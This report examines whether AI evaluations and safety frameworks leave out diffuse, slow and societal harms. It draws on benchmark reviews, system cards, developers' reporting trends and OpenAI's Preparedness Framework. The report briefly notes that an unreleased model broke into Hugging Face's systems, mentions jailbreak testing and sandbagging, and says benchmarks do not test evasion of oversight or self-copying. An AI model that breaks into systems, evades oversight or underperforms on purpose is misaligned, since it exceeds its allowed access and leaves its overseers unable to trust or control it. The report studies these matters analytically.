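# Whether AI evaluations leave out diffuse, slow and societal harms

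## What AI evaluations measure and what makes a harm diffuse, slow or societal

AI evaluations measure what an AI system does and what happens when people use it. Developers use them to guide a model's training and to judge whether it is ready for release. Regulators, buyers and journalists use the results to compare models. Most evaluations give a single model questions or tasks and score its answers within minutes or hours. Critics object that tests on this scale miss many harms. Some harms are tiny for each person but large across a population, some take years to appear, and some affect courts, news media or labour markets rather than the user. How far the critics are right depends on which tests and which harms they mean.

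### From a test question to a release decision

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a survey from Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) break a typical evaluation into steps. The evaluator picks a target, such as a risk of harm, turns it into something observable, measures it, and judges the result against some standard of "good" or "safe enough". The judgement involves values, and so does the choice of target, since picking one means passing over others. An evaluation suite is the whole set of tests that an evaluator runs on a model.

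A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes the usual parts: a dataset of test cases, labels that mark the desired answers, and a metric that turns a model's answers into a score. The choice of metric can change a model's score. HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of medical answers for clinicians, awards points against a rubric, so longer answers tend to earn more points. OpenAI therefore takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 68.2 before this correction, with answers averaging 3,185 characters, and 64.7 after it. Both scores are correct, but they rest on different views of what a good answer is. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that nearly every paper had at least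 one weakness in the links between what it set out to measure, the task and the metric.

The Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and publishes its test results. This report uses "scorecard" for any published summary of evaluation results, including system cards, leaderboards and the indexes that grade companies on safety. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains a developer's written rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit new Californian and EU rules, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

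The Astra card's test for emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, shows how these instruments connect. A deliberately difficult simulated user talks with the model, responding to what the model says. A grader then checks the model's replies against OpenAI's policies. (For a similar test of GPT-5, OpenAI used another language model as the grader.) The score is the share of the model's messages that break no policy, so if one of twenty replies in a conversation breaks a policy, the other nineteen still count as safe. Astra scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

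That score measures how often the model's replies broke a rule, not the rate of harm. OpenAI built the conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. No humans took part, so the score does not measure whether anyone became more or less dependent.

The Preparedness Framework sets out how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not, or needs deeper study. If it has, the group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI's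 leadership makes the final decision. Astra went through this process for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it reached the "Critical" level, the higher of the framework's two, and the company strengthened its protections and released the model.

OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets none for users' emotional reliance on a chatbot, so the framework doesn't oblige anyone to act on a bad emotional-reliance score. OpenAI does write in the system card of a "safety bar" for model behaviour, so a terrible score could presumably still delay a launch.

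### Three properties of harm

People who complain that AI evaluations miss some harms tend to conflate three properties. A harm is diffuse if it is small or unlikely for each person but large in total. It is long-horizon if it appears only after months or years. (People also use "horizon" for the length of task an AI agent can complete, which is a separate idea.) A harm is societal if it damages something shared, such as institutions, markets, public knowledge or the environment, and it can affect people who have never used AI.

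"Diffuse", "slow" and "societal" describe different properties of a harm, and at least one assessment procedure treats them separately. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI projects, has the project team estimate how many people an impact could reach, over what timescale, and what proportion of a given group it could affect. It also warns that cumulative impacts can be much harder to identify than harms a system causes directly.

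Societal harm is the easiest of the three properties to misread, because harm to a very large number of individuals can look like harm to society. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, separates the two using the example of a biased facial-recognition system. A person of colour whom the system treats wrongly suffers individual harm, and the sum of these individual harms is collective harm. The system also causes societal harm, because it damages the interest that everyone has, whatever their colour and whether or not it ever scanned them, in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Diffuse harm is collective, since it is a sum of harms to individuals, and that sum does not include societal harm.

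Smuha observes that societal harm often arrives late and through accumulation. It doesn't have to. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly dropped. That harm was societal and had neither of the other properties: it was sudden, and it came from one image. (One could call the shareholders' losses diffuse, but the dip was brief, and those who did not sell lost little.)

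A harm can also build up gradually without being diffuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, describes users who came to rely on a chatbot more and more over weeks, losing sleep and withdrawing socially, until in some cases relatives called the emergency services. Weeks is a short time for a long-horizon harm, but the harm accumulated in the same way. There was rarely a single catastrophic reply, and each of these people was severely harmed.

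A loss of trust in online sources is diffuse, slow and societal. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gave it as an example of a harm so complex and diffuse that it may be difficult to hold any one company liable. Each fake article or video reduces a reader's confidence only a little, and the decline takes a long time to show. It affects everyone, including people who never use a chatbot, because genuine evidence becomes harder to establish. Weidinger and colleagues list real cases of people dismissing authentic recordings in court as synthetic.

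People also tend to make few complaints about a harm with these properties, and complaints would otherwise be a second way to find it. One reason is what Smuha calls the threshold problem, in which the damage to each person is too small to be worth challenging. Another is delay, because the cause is hard to establish by the time the harm appears.

### The sum behind diffuse harm

The arithmetic of diffuse harm is a single multiplication:

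total harm = people exposed × probability of harm × severity

If a service has 1.2 billion weekly users and a harm reaches 1 in 10,000 of them, it affects 120,000 people. If each of them loses one day of normal life, the total loss is 120,000 days, or about 329 years. Averaged over all users, the loss is less than nine seconds each, which makes the harm easy to dismiss.

Risk regulation usually considers severity and probability, and *Quantifying Harm* (2022) notes that the proposal for the EU's AI Act used both. A diffuse harm is large because many people are exposed to it. All three factors are harder to estimate than the example suggests, especially probability, which has to refer to a period of time. If 1 in 10,000 is a weekly chance, the harm reaches 6.24 million people in a year when it strikes different people every week, or 120,000 people, each much worse off, when it strikes the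 same people every week. An evaluator cannot tell these cases apart without following individuals over time. The probability should also include only the risk added by the service, because some of the 1.2 billion people would have come to the same harm anyway.

The failure rate in the formula also has to come from real use. In the system card for its 2025 model GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguished offline evaluations, which use conversations close to a worst case, from online measurements, which can show how common a risk is among actual users. Using the failure rate from offline evaluations would greatly inflate the total. Online measurements are closer to what the formula requires, but they don't show what happened to the person after the conversation.

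*Quantifying Harm* raises an objection to adding up harms at all, which is that a plain sum treats one person's unit of harm as identical to another's. It compares two hypothetical policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The totals are equal even if one policy's victims are scattered at random and the other's all belong to one small minority, which most people would think worse. A useful total can still need a second figure to show how the harm is distributed.

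For societal harm the multiplication can fail outright, because it assumes that what happens to one person does not depend on how many others are exposed. One student drafting an essay with a chatbot hardly changes the variety of essays, but if every student uses the same model, that variety may shrink a good deal, even if no single essay is worse. Weidinger and colleagues list this kind of homogeneity among the risks that emerge only at the level of the whole system.

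### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations into three layers according to what the evaluator looks at, and use misinformation as their example.

At the capability layer, evaluators examine the AI system alone, including its outputs, training data and filters. For misinformation, they check how often the model produces false statements. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of open-ended questions, measures how likely a model is to give false answers learned from human writing. Developers can run tests like this before release and as often as they like.

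A false statement misleads people only if they believe it. A synthetic video of a cat scuba diving is false but harmless, as Weidinger and colleagues note, while a genuine photograph with a wrong caption can mislead many people. Evaluators at the human interaction layer therefore test with human participants whether people can recognise synthetic content, whether it deceives them, and whether talking with the system changes their beliefs. Some of these effects appear only after repeated exposure, so detecting them requires a longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly over time.

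At the systemic impact layer, evaluators look at the society, economy or natural environment around the system. They ask whether public trust in the media has fallen and how much false synthetic content is in circulation. One group of researchers tested an AI system's effect on the supply of human-written material on the open web by comparing activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with more and less access to the system. Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluators can anticipate societal harms but can measure them only after deployment, because the harms take time and a certain amount of use to appear.

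A gain at one layer can come with a loss at another. For example, labelling synthetic content seems to improve the product, but earlier research suggests that the labels may also make people find unlabelled content more believable, whether or not it is true.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) similarly divides a model's effects into three levels. Primary effects are the model's immediate outputs, secondary effects are what those outputs lead to in everyday life and work, and tertiary effects are what those changes add up to over longer periods.

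The layers correspond poorly to the properties of harm. Damage to the environment is a societal harm, but an evaluator can measure a proxy for it, a model's energy use, at the capability layer rather than the systemic one. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which divides evaluations into two levels instead of three, counts environmental costs among the "base-level" matters that one can assess independently of deployment, and puts inequality and effects on labour at the level of people and society. Diffuse harm may be visible only across a population, even though it happens to individual users, because the effect on each user may be too small for any user study at the human interaction layer to detect. Most existing evaluations are at the capability layer.

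### Three ways to leave a harm out

Saying that evaluations leave out a harm can mean that nobody has named it. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's national trade agency, makes this criticism of EU law, arguing that its rules address technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals but not the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

Leaving out a harm can also mean that people have named it but nobody tests for it. Weidinger and colleagues' catalogue of harms includes loss of skill through over-reliance and the undermining of creative work, but when they looked for evaluations of harms to human autonomy, the economy and the environment, they found few.

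Leaving out a harm can also mean that evaluators test for it but the result doesn't affect the verdict. Emotional reliance in the Astra card comes close to this. It has a test and a published score, but the Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Identifying a harm that nobody has named takes foresight, or someone who listens to the people it affects. If a harm has been named but has no test, someone has to develop a method and fund its use. If a score exists but doesn't affect decisions, the decision rule has to change, because another test will not help. Weidinger and colleagues ask for something similar when they write that evaluations must exist, happen regularly and "have teeth".

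Calling the omission *systematic* means that the gaps follow from the properties of the harms, not from chance or the youth of the field. Some gaps clearly do come from the field's youth. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues found hardly any evaluations of audio or video, and suggested that this was partly because systems that produce text had spread first. That gap should close as audio and video systems become more widely used. But an evaluator working before release cannot observe a decline of trust in public information, even with an unlimited budget, because the decline happens only after years of public use. If the omission is systematic, the same types of harm should stay missing across developers and years even as the number of tests grows, whereas gaps that come only from the field's youth should be scattered and filling in.

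## What reviews of existing evaluations find missing

Since 2023, several research teams have collected many AI evaluations, sorted them into categories and counted them. The teams agree that most evaluations test a model on its own, but they agree much less about which harms go untested, because each team chose different categories, and the largest review of social impacts did not count evaluations of a model's effects on society.

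### Most tests examine the model alone

Google DeepMind's 2023 survey, which introduced the capability, human interaction and systemic impact layers, also included an early count of safety evaluations. The team gathered the evaluations its members knew of by 10 October 2023, kept those that had been applied to a generative AI system, and coded each by layer, type of harm and medium (text, images, audio or video). Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, put 85.6% of the evaluations at the capability layer, 9.1% at human interaction and 5.3% at systemic impact.

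At the time of the review, ChatGPT was less than a year old, so hardly anyone could have finished a study of its effects on an institution. The rule for inclusion lowered the last figure further, because the team left out any method that nobody had yet used on generative AI, including existing methods for measuring public trust in the media.

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations and described three gaps. Few tests dealt with anything other than text (a "modality gap"), several known risks had no tests (a "risk coverage gap"), and most tests ignored the setting in which people use a model (a "context gap"). Nearly the same people wrote the 2023 survey, and Weidinger and Isaac had already named the same three gaps, so the paper expands on an earlier finding rather than independently confirming it.

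A second team, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, found something similar when they reviewed measures of AI ethics. Their paper is also titled *Measuring what Matters* but is separate from the review of 445 benchmarks. They searched computing papers published between January 2017 and August 2023 and collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy, transparency and other principles from 257 of them. For each measure, they recorded which part of an AI system it examines, sometimes more than one. Of the measures, 57.3% examine the model itself, 42.6% its outputs, and 25.4% the interaction between users and outputs.

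That last share is much higher than DeepMind's 9.1%, partly because the ethics literature contains many measures of trust, nearly all of which concern how people respond to a system. Rismani and colleagues found no papers that discussed using their measures for long-term monitoring, apart from a few that tracked energy use or emissions through training and deployment. They also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model, to harm that users later experienced.

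The most recent of these counts covers only safety benchmarks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 of them, stopping when new ones showed no new patterns. In 68%, the model receives one prompt and gives one reply, and 89% use a fixed set of test data. The search terms included the word "benchmark", so studies of users or whole economies were unlikely to be included, and the 68% may not hold for other kinds of evaluation.

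### What developers report about their own models

Another way to look for omissions is to read what developers release, since a regulator or buyer can't use a test that a developer runs but never publishes. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Reuel, Ghosh, Chim and colleagues, reviews 186 reports that developers published alongside a new model and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. Evaluations by the model's developer are called first-party, and all others third-party.

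The team scored every source on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. A source got 0 for a subject it did not evaluate and 1 for a vague mention. It got 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the result. (For environmental and financial costs, details of hardware or resource use could also earn points.)

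First-party evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the team selected the sources differently. It found third-party evaluations by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias was included because it evaluated bias, and it was almost certain to score well on that subject. The team included developers' reports because they accompanied a model, and gave them zero for every subject they skipped. The comparison does show that third parties describe their tests more fully, but not that they fill the gaps for every model. They concentrate on popular models, most of them American.

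On some subjects, outsiders cannot make up for what developers leave out. Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8.06%) covered data and moderation labour, and there was little third-party work on it either. An outsider needs only access to a model to test it for bias, but to assess working conditions they need to know how many people the developer hired, in which countries and for what tasks.

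The scores also change over time. The review gives them by quarter. The figures below are yearly averages for the release reports, weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

| Year of release | Models | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental costs | Privacy | Data and moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
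| 2024 | 74 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 2025 (first three quarters) | 47 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

In 2022 developers reported environmental costs in more detail than any other subject in the table. That reporting fell sharply in 2023, held roughly steady in 2024 and fell again in 2025. Bias reporting fell more gradually, and in the last quarter of the data it rose from 0.32 to 1.09, while environmental reporting did not recover. That quarter contains only 11 models, so the rise in bias reporting could be the start of a recovery or could just reflect which companies happened to release models that summer.

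This fall is probably due in part to new developers entering the market who never reported much, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta published strong bias evaluations for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vague mentions for its most recent one. The team saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

Environmental reporting was uncommon even at its peak. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) checked 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. No developer published energy or emissions figures for any of these models before 2019, and the share with such figures peaked at 10% in 2022. Scores in the other review are higher because it covered a narrower group of developers and also gave credit for describing hardware. So a minority of prominent developers once reported their environmental impact, some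 of them in detail, and most then stopped. By May 2025, according to Luccioni and colleagues, 84% of the usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, went to models whose developers had released no information that could be used to estimate environmental impact.

Other scorecards support the same conclusion, though they also have weaknesses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier, but the drop is poor evidence of growing secrecy because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and deliberately made several others stricter. The index also found that ten companies disclosed none of the key environmental information. This is better evidence of a gap in disclosure because it does not depend on a comparison between years.

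*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, which are similar to system cards but shorter. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards, and safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. The review counted whether a card had a heading for each category, which is a low standard.

### The reasons developers gave

Scores do not show why a company stopped reporting something. In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers for 45 to 90 minutes each and promised them anonymity.

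Several described commercial and political pressures on what companies evaluate and report. One said that "the environment has become a touchy subject", and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Another said that their company gave bias reasonable consideration but did not prioritize it, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

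The interviewees explained the attention to sensitive content in the same terms. One said that business customers worry about their reputations, so corporate risk management already covers toxic output, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. This plausibly explains why a harm that can be proved with one screenshot gets more tests than one that shows up only in statistics.

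Some of the reasons were practical and not a matter of will. One interviewee said that most of the categories lack any meaningful evaluation and that designing new ones is "incredibly time consuming". A person at a non-profit developer said that it did not have the research staff. Even energy is complicated to evaluate, because emissions depend on the local electricity supply and some companies that rent out computing power won't tell a developer where the data centre is.

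Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of these motives is, and the researchers struggled to recruit people outside Europe and North America. Still, employees have little reason to invent unflattering motives for their employers, so these remarks are more credible than a press statement.

According to Luccioni and colleagues, methods for measuring AI's environmental impact improved while disclosure fell. If measurement difficulty were the main obstacle, reporting should have become more common. Reporting also varied widely between developers. In a selection of 16 developers from the review, Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 on environmental costs, Google 1.13 and OpenAI 0.29, while Anthropic and Mistral scored zero. If one company can report its environmental impact, its direct competitors' failure to do so is at least partly a choice.

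On labour, by contrast, eleven of the same 16 developers scored zero and none averaged above 0.67. No large company has shown that detailed reporting is practical, so the scores alone cannot establish whether developers are unwilling to report or lack a method for doing so.

### Which harms the reviews count

These findings bear less directly on the critics' complaint than they seem to. The Reuel team scored only base-level matters and excluded effects on people and society, including trust, inequality, concentration of authority, employment and damage to ecosystems. This was sensible, because these effects depend on how and where people use a model, which its developer often doesn't know. A low average in this review is therefore not evidence that evaluators neglect public trust or labour markets, since the team didn't measure how often evaluations cover them.

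The review covers two subjects in which the burden falls largely on people other than the user: environmental costs and the treatment of data workers. In 2025 they scored 0.23 and 0.06, compared with 0.81 for sensitive content. This fits the idea that evaluators overlook harm to outsiders, but privacy, which is mostly a matter of harm to individuals, scored only 0.24, so societal harms are evidently not the only ones that go unreported.

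Rismani and colleagues put 205 of the 791 measures (26%) in a category for harm to society. All 205 concern either loss of information or the environment, and none concerns cultural, socio-economic or political harm. Most of them (139) measure transparency, such as how well users understand an explanation of a model's decision. Many people would classify those as measures of harm to the user. Without them, 66 measures remain, or about 8% of the total.

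Yu and colleagues took a different approach and sorted their 210 benchmarks by what people know about a risk, using a grid from risk management:

- 170 benchmarks test "known knowns", risks that researchers have documented and that evaluators check for with tests written in advance. A set of fixed prompts for eliciting toxic replies is an example.
- 33 test "known unknowns", risks that people expect but do not fully understand. Some of these benchmarks automatically generate new attacks on a model's safeguards.
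- 5 test "unknown knowns", problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but that safety tests generally overlook, such as the tendency of models to fail on data unlike their training data.
- 2 test "unknown unknowns", by looking for behaviour that nobody predicted, such as herding among several AI agents.

The imbalance is striking, but diffuse harm is not the same thing as unknown harm. Loss of trust in online sources is thoroughly known, in the sense that people have been writing about it for years, and a benchmark for it could sit in the first group. The 170 show that benchmark designers mostly look for failures that they specified beforehand. They do not show how many of those failures would be slow, or spread thinly, or societal. (The coding involved a lot of judgement, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.)

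Two other figures from the same study are more relevant to diffuse harm. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, which leaves out both how many people are exposed and how severe the harm is. Yu and colleagues propose weighting failure rates by how often such requests occur in real use. Only 34% of the benchmarks list which risks they cover and which they leave out, so readers of the other two-thirds have no warning that something is missing.

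### "Systemic" risks are often sudden

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice tells developers how to comply. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much standard benchmarks test the model abilities and tendencies listed in the Code. They used an AI model to label each of the 194,955 questions in six benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies the question tests. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts. The team then worked out which abilities and tendencies contribute to each of the Code's four main systemic risks.

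| Systemic risk | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

None of the questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, all of which matter for loss of control.

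"Systemic" is a legal term here, and it refers more to the scale of a harm than to its speed. A cyberattack on a power grid would be systemic even if it lasted only an afternoon, and a model that escaped its operators' control might also do its damage quickly. The three risks with hardly any questions are therefore mostly risks of sudden catastrophe, so their near absence from these benchmarks is weak evidence about whether evaluations leave out slow or diffuse harms.

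Of the four risks, manipulation most easily takes a diffuse form, since someone could shift the beliefs of a large population a little at a time. It is also the one that appears to be covered, but almost entirely because Prandi and colleagues included questions about bias and hallucination (the tendency of models to make things up) in the category. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects that makes up 59% of the whole set. A wrong answer to a chemistry question therefore counts as a sign of hallucination, and Prandi and colleagues themselves call this coverage shallow. Only 642 questions concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and counting only those reduces the coverage of manipulation from 88% to 0.3%.

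The zeros cover only six well-known public benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. Developers have separate tests for dangerous abilities, such as those that OpenAI runs under its safety framework. Prandi and colleagues list a biosecurity benchmark among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but it is not one of the six. The zeros therefore show only that a high score on the usual public benchmarks is almost no evidence about three of the Code's four risks.

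### From a count to a systematic omission

Inferring from these counts that evaluations *systematically* leave out diffuse, slow and societal harms has several weaknesses. The most obvious is that the reviewer's choice of categories can hide or exaggerate a gap. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares a list of AI harms built from Reddit comments with an established list from MIT. The Reddit list includes over-reliance on AI and the flood of AI-generated content but not environmental harm, perhaps because people complain about what they experience directly, and chatbot users don't see a data centre's emissions. A reviewer who started from the Reddit list would have missed the collapse in environmental reporting.

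Counting also gives every evaluation the same weight. A set of 200 prompts and a two-year study of a national labour market each add one to the total, though we might learn far more from the second. Nobody has established what the right proportions would be, either. A developer has to repeat its capability tests for each new model, whereas one good study of trust in the news could serve for many models, so even a well-designed system might have far more evaluations at the capability layer than at the systemic one. The 5.3% is therefore weaker evidence of a gap than it seems. Rauh and colleagues' finding that some known risks had no evaluations at all is stronger evidence, because zero is too few whatever the right proportions are.

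Companies may also run tests that reviewers could not see because the results were never published. The interviewee whose company downplays bias implied that the company does at least some work on the subject. Other evaluations are public but appeared where reviewers did not look. Rismani and colleagues searched computing databases, and an economist would not publish a study of wages there. If such studies exist but never reach a scorecard, they need to be connected to decisions about models, and inventing more tests would not help.

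Data and moderation labour fits the pattern of a systematic omission, since its scores were low at nearly every developer and fell every year after 2022. Scores for environmental impact declined from a respectable level and varied widely between companies. This is also a systematic omission of a kind, but developers can estimate the energy used in training before release, so the cause cannot be that the harm is impossible to observe by then. The more likely cause is that most of the harm falls on outsiders, while publishing it would embarrass the developer.

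The reviews' counts give little evidence on whether evaluations omit slow damage to institutions, public knowledge or the labour market. The 2023 survey found few evaluations of these effects, but there had been few effects to evaluate by then. Rismani and colleagues found no measures of cultural, socio-economic or political harm in papers from the same period. The largest later review excluded these effects from its scope, and no later review repeats the 2023 count using the same three layers. Evaluations probably do omit these harms, since existing tests rarely involve users, time or a social setting, but this is mostly an inference from the reviews.

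### Signs of change in 2026

No review from 2026 appears to show coverage of these harms improving overall, though there is progress in some areas. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, assembled 19 public benchmarks that together address all four of the EU Code's systemic risks, including loss of control, and used them to grade 18 models. Some of the apparent rapid progress since Bench-2-CoP, which found near-empty categories, comes from selection, because Emmerson and colleagues looked for benchmarks that fitted the four risks, while Prandi and colleagues began with those developers cite most often. Either way, enough public tests for loss of control now exist for a small team to build a scorecard from them.

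The progress concerns the Code's four risks, which include slow or cumulative harm only when it takes the form of manipulation. Emmerson and colleagues reworded benchmark questions and placed them in realistic scenarios, then had a person check whether the new versions still tested the same harm. The new versions did so least reliably for manipulation, which suggests that manipulation depends more on context than the other three risks do. The researchers acknowledge that coverage is uneven across the four risks. When they asked 21 people to try the scorecard, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores do not represent.

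New benchmarks are also covering more subjects. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) offers tests of model behaviour that could affect people's wellbeing. It says the existing gap in coverage is partly because clinicians, teachers and others who see such effects often lack the technical skills to build a benchmark.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) has a section on environmental safety with seven topics, including pollution, biodiversity and the environmental footprint of AI itself. It measures how often a model gives a harmful answer. With jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, several models gave harmful answers more than half the time on more than one topic. These results are useful for judging what a model will say or help with, but they don't measure how much electricity or water it consumes. A future review of evaluation coverage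 could therefore record environmental harm as tested even if every developer had stopped publishing its energy use.

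## How safety frameworks and laws select the harms to be tested

Most of the test results that can stop a release have a threshold in the developer's safety framework, so whether the framework includes a harm can matter more than how many benchmarks exist for it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does cover cybersecurity. In August 2026 the company had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The framework requires safeguards during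 development for any model at the Critical level, before anyone outside the company can use it, though the break-in alone might have led to a pause.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI calls the areas of ability that have thresholds Tracked Categories. In version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, OpenAI gives five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks the ability behind it:

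- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the most advanced AI to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
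- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

A slow harm can still meet the fifth criterion if nobody can remedy it. OpenAI also applies the criteria with some flexibility, as part of what it calls a holistic assessment. For example, it tracks AI self-improvement, even though faster AI research injures nobody by itself. Its stated worry is a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" with consequences that might be impossible to reverse. OpenAI will therefore track a capability that could lead to severe harm indirectly, at least when it fears the harm would be irreversible.

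### Loss of professional skill under the five criteria

Suppose radiologists read scans with an AI model's help for ten years and gradually become worse at spotting tumours without it. Patients are then harmed when the model makes a mistake that a radiologist would once have caught. OpenAI doesn't list this harm among its categories, so what follows is one reading of the criteria.

The harm is plausible, since people who stop practising a skill usually lose some of it. It could also be severe. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no time limit and does not require the damage to come from one event, so small losses could add up to it. If loss of skill across many professions cost $5,000 a year for each of 20 million workers, the total would be $100 billion a year, and would reach the hundreds of billions after two years. (These figures are invented.)

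It is debatable whether the harm is net new. Automation weakened people's skills long before 2021, including those of pilots who relied on autopilot. But the criterion takes scale into account, and no single tool in 2021 could do much of the routine work of radiologists, translators and programmers.

Measurability is a bigger problem, because the criterion requires a test of the model. A hospital could measure the loss of skill by having its radiologists read some scans unaided every year, but that would test the radiologists. The obvious test of the model is how accurately it reads scans, but accuracy does not closely track the harm. A more accurate model may lead radiologists to rely on it more, but it also leaves them fewer mistakes to catch.

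The loss of professional skill clearly fails OpenAI's fifth criterion, that a harm be immediate or irremediable. Nobody feels the loss immediately, and a hospital that notices it can make its radiologists practise without the model. The loss probably also fails the second criterion, that a harm be measurable. Even if OpenAI dropped the fifth criterion, it would still have no test on which to base a threshold.

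### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, and removed it in version 2. Under the first version, a model would have reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

In its brief explanation for the removal, OpenAI writes that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It says it supports some of these solutions, such as technical standards and state laws for recording where a piece of media came from. It also writes that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria. The passage refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests that OpenAI didn't consider these risks severe enough, but the company doesn't say how it reached that view. It continued to study how persuasive its models are, to ban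 their use for political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigate influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion covertly.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) carried a headline that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". This slightly overstates the change, because in the updated framework OpenAI moved persuasion to other policies and did not call it harmless.

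The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), found the explanation unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this let OpenAI off the hook. (He also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which called the company's reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". This is entertaining but not much of an argument, since language models will criticise most things on request.)

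The severity argument works for modest persuasion but not for the first version's Critical level. Anyone with a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests could surely do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI might reply that such a model is not plausible, but plausibility is a different criterion from severity, and a claim about what future models can do is worth checking from time to time.

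OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category. Version 2 of its framework introduced these categories for abilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop tests for them, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings periodically. Nuclear and radiological weapons, previously a tracked area, became a Research Category, as did four other areas, including a model's ability to underperform deliberately in tests. Failing the criteria explains why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but not why it left persuasion out of the Research Categories, since all of them fail the criteria too.

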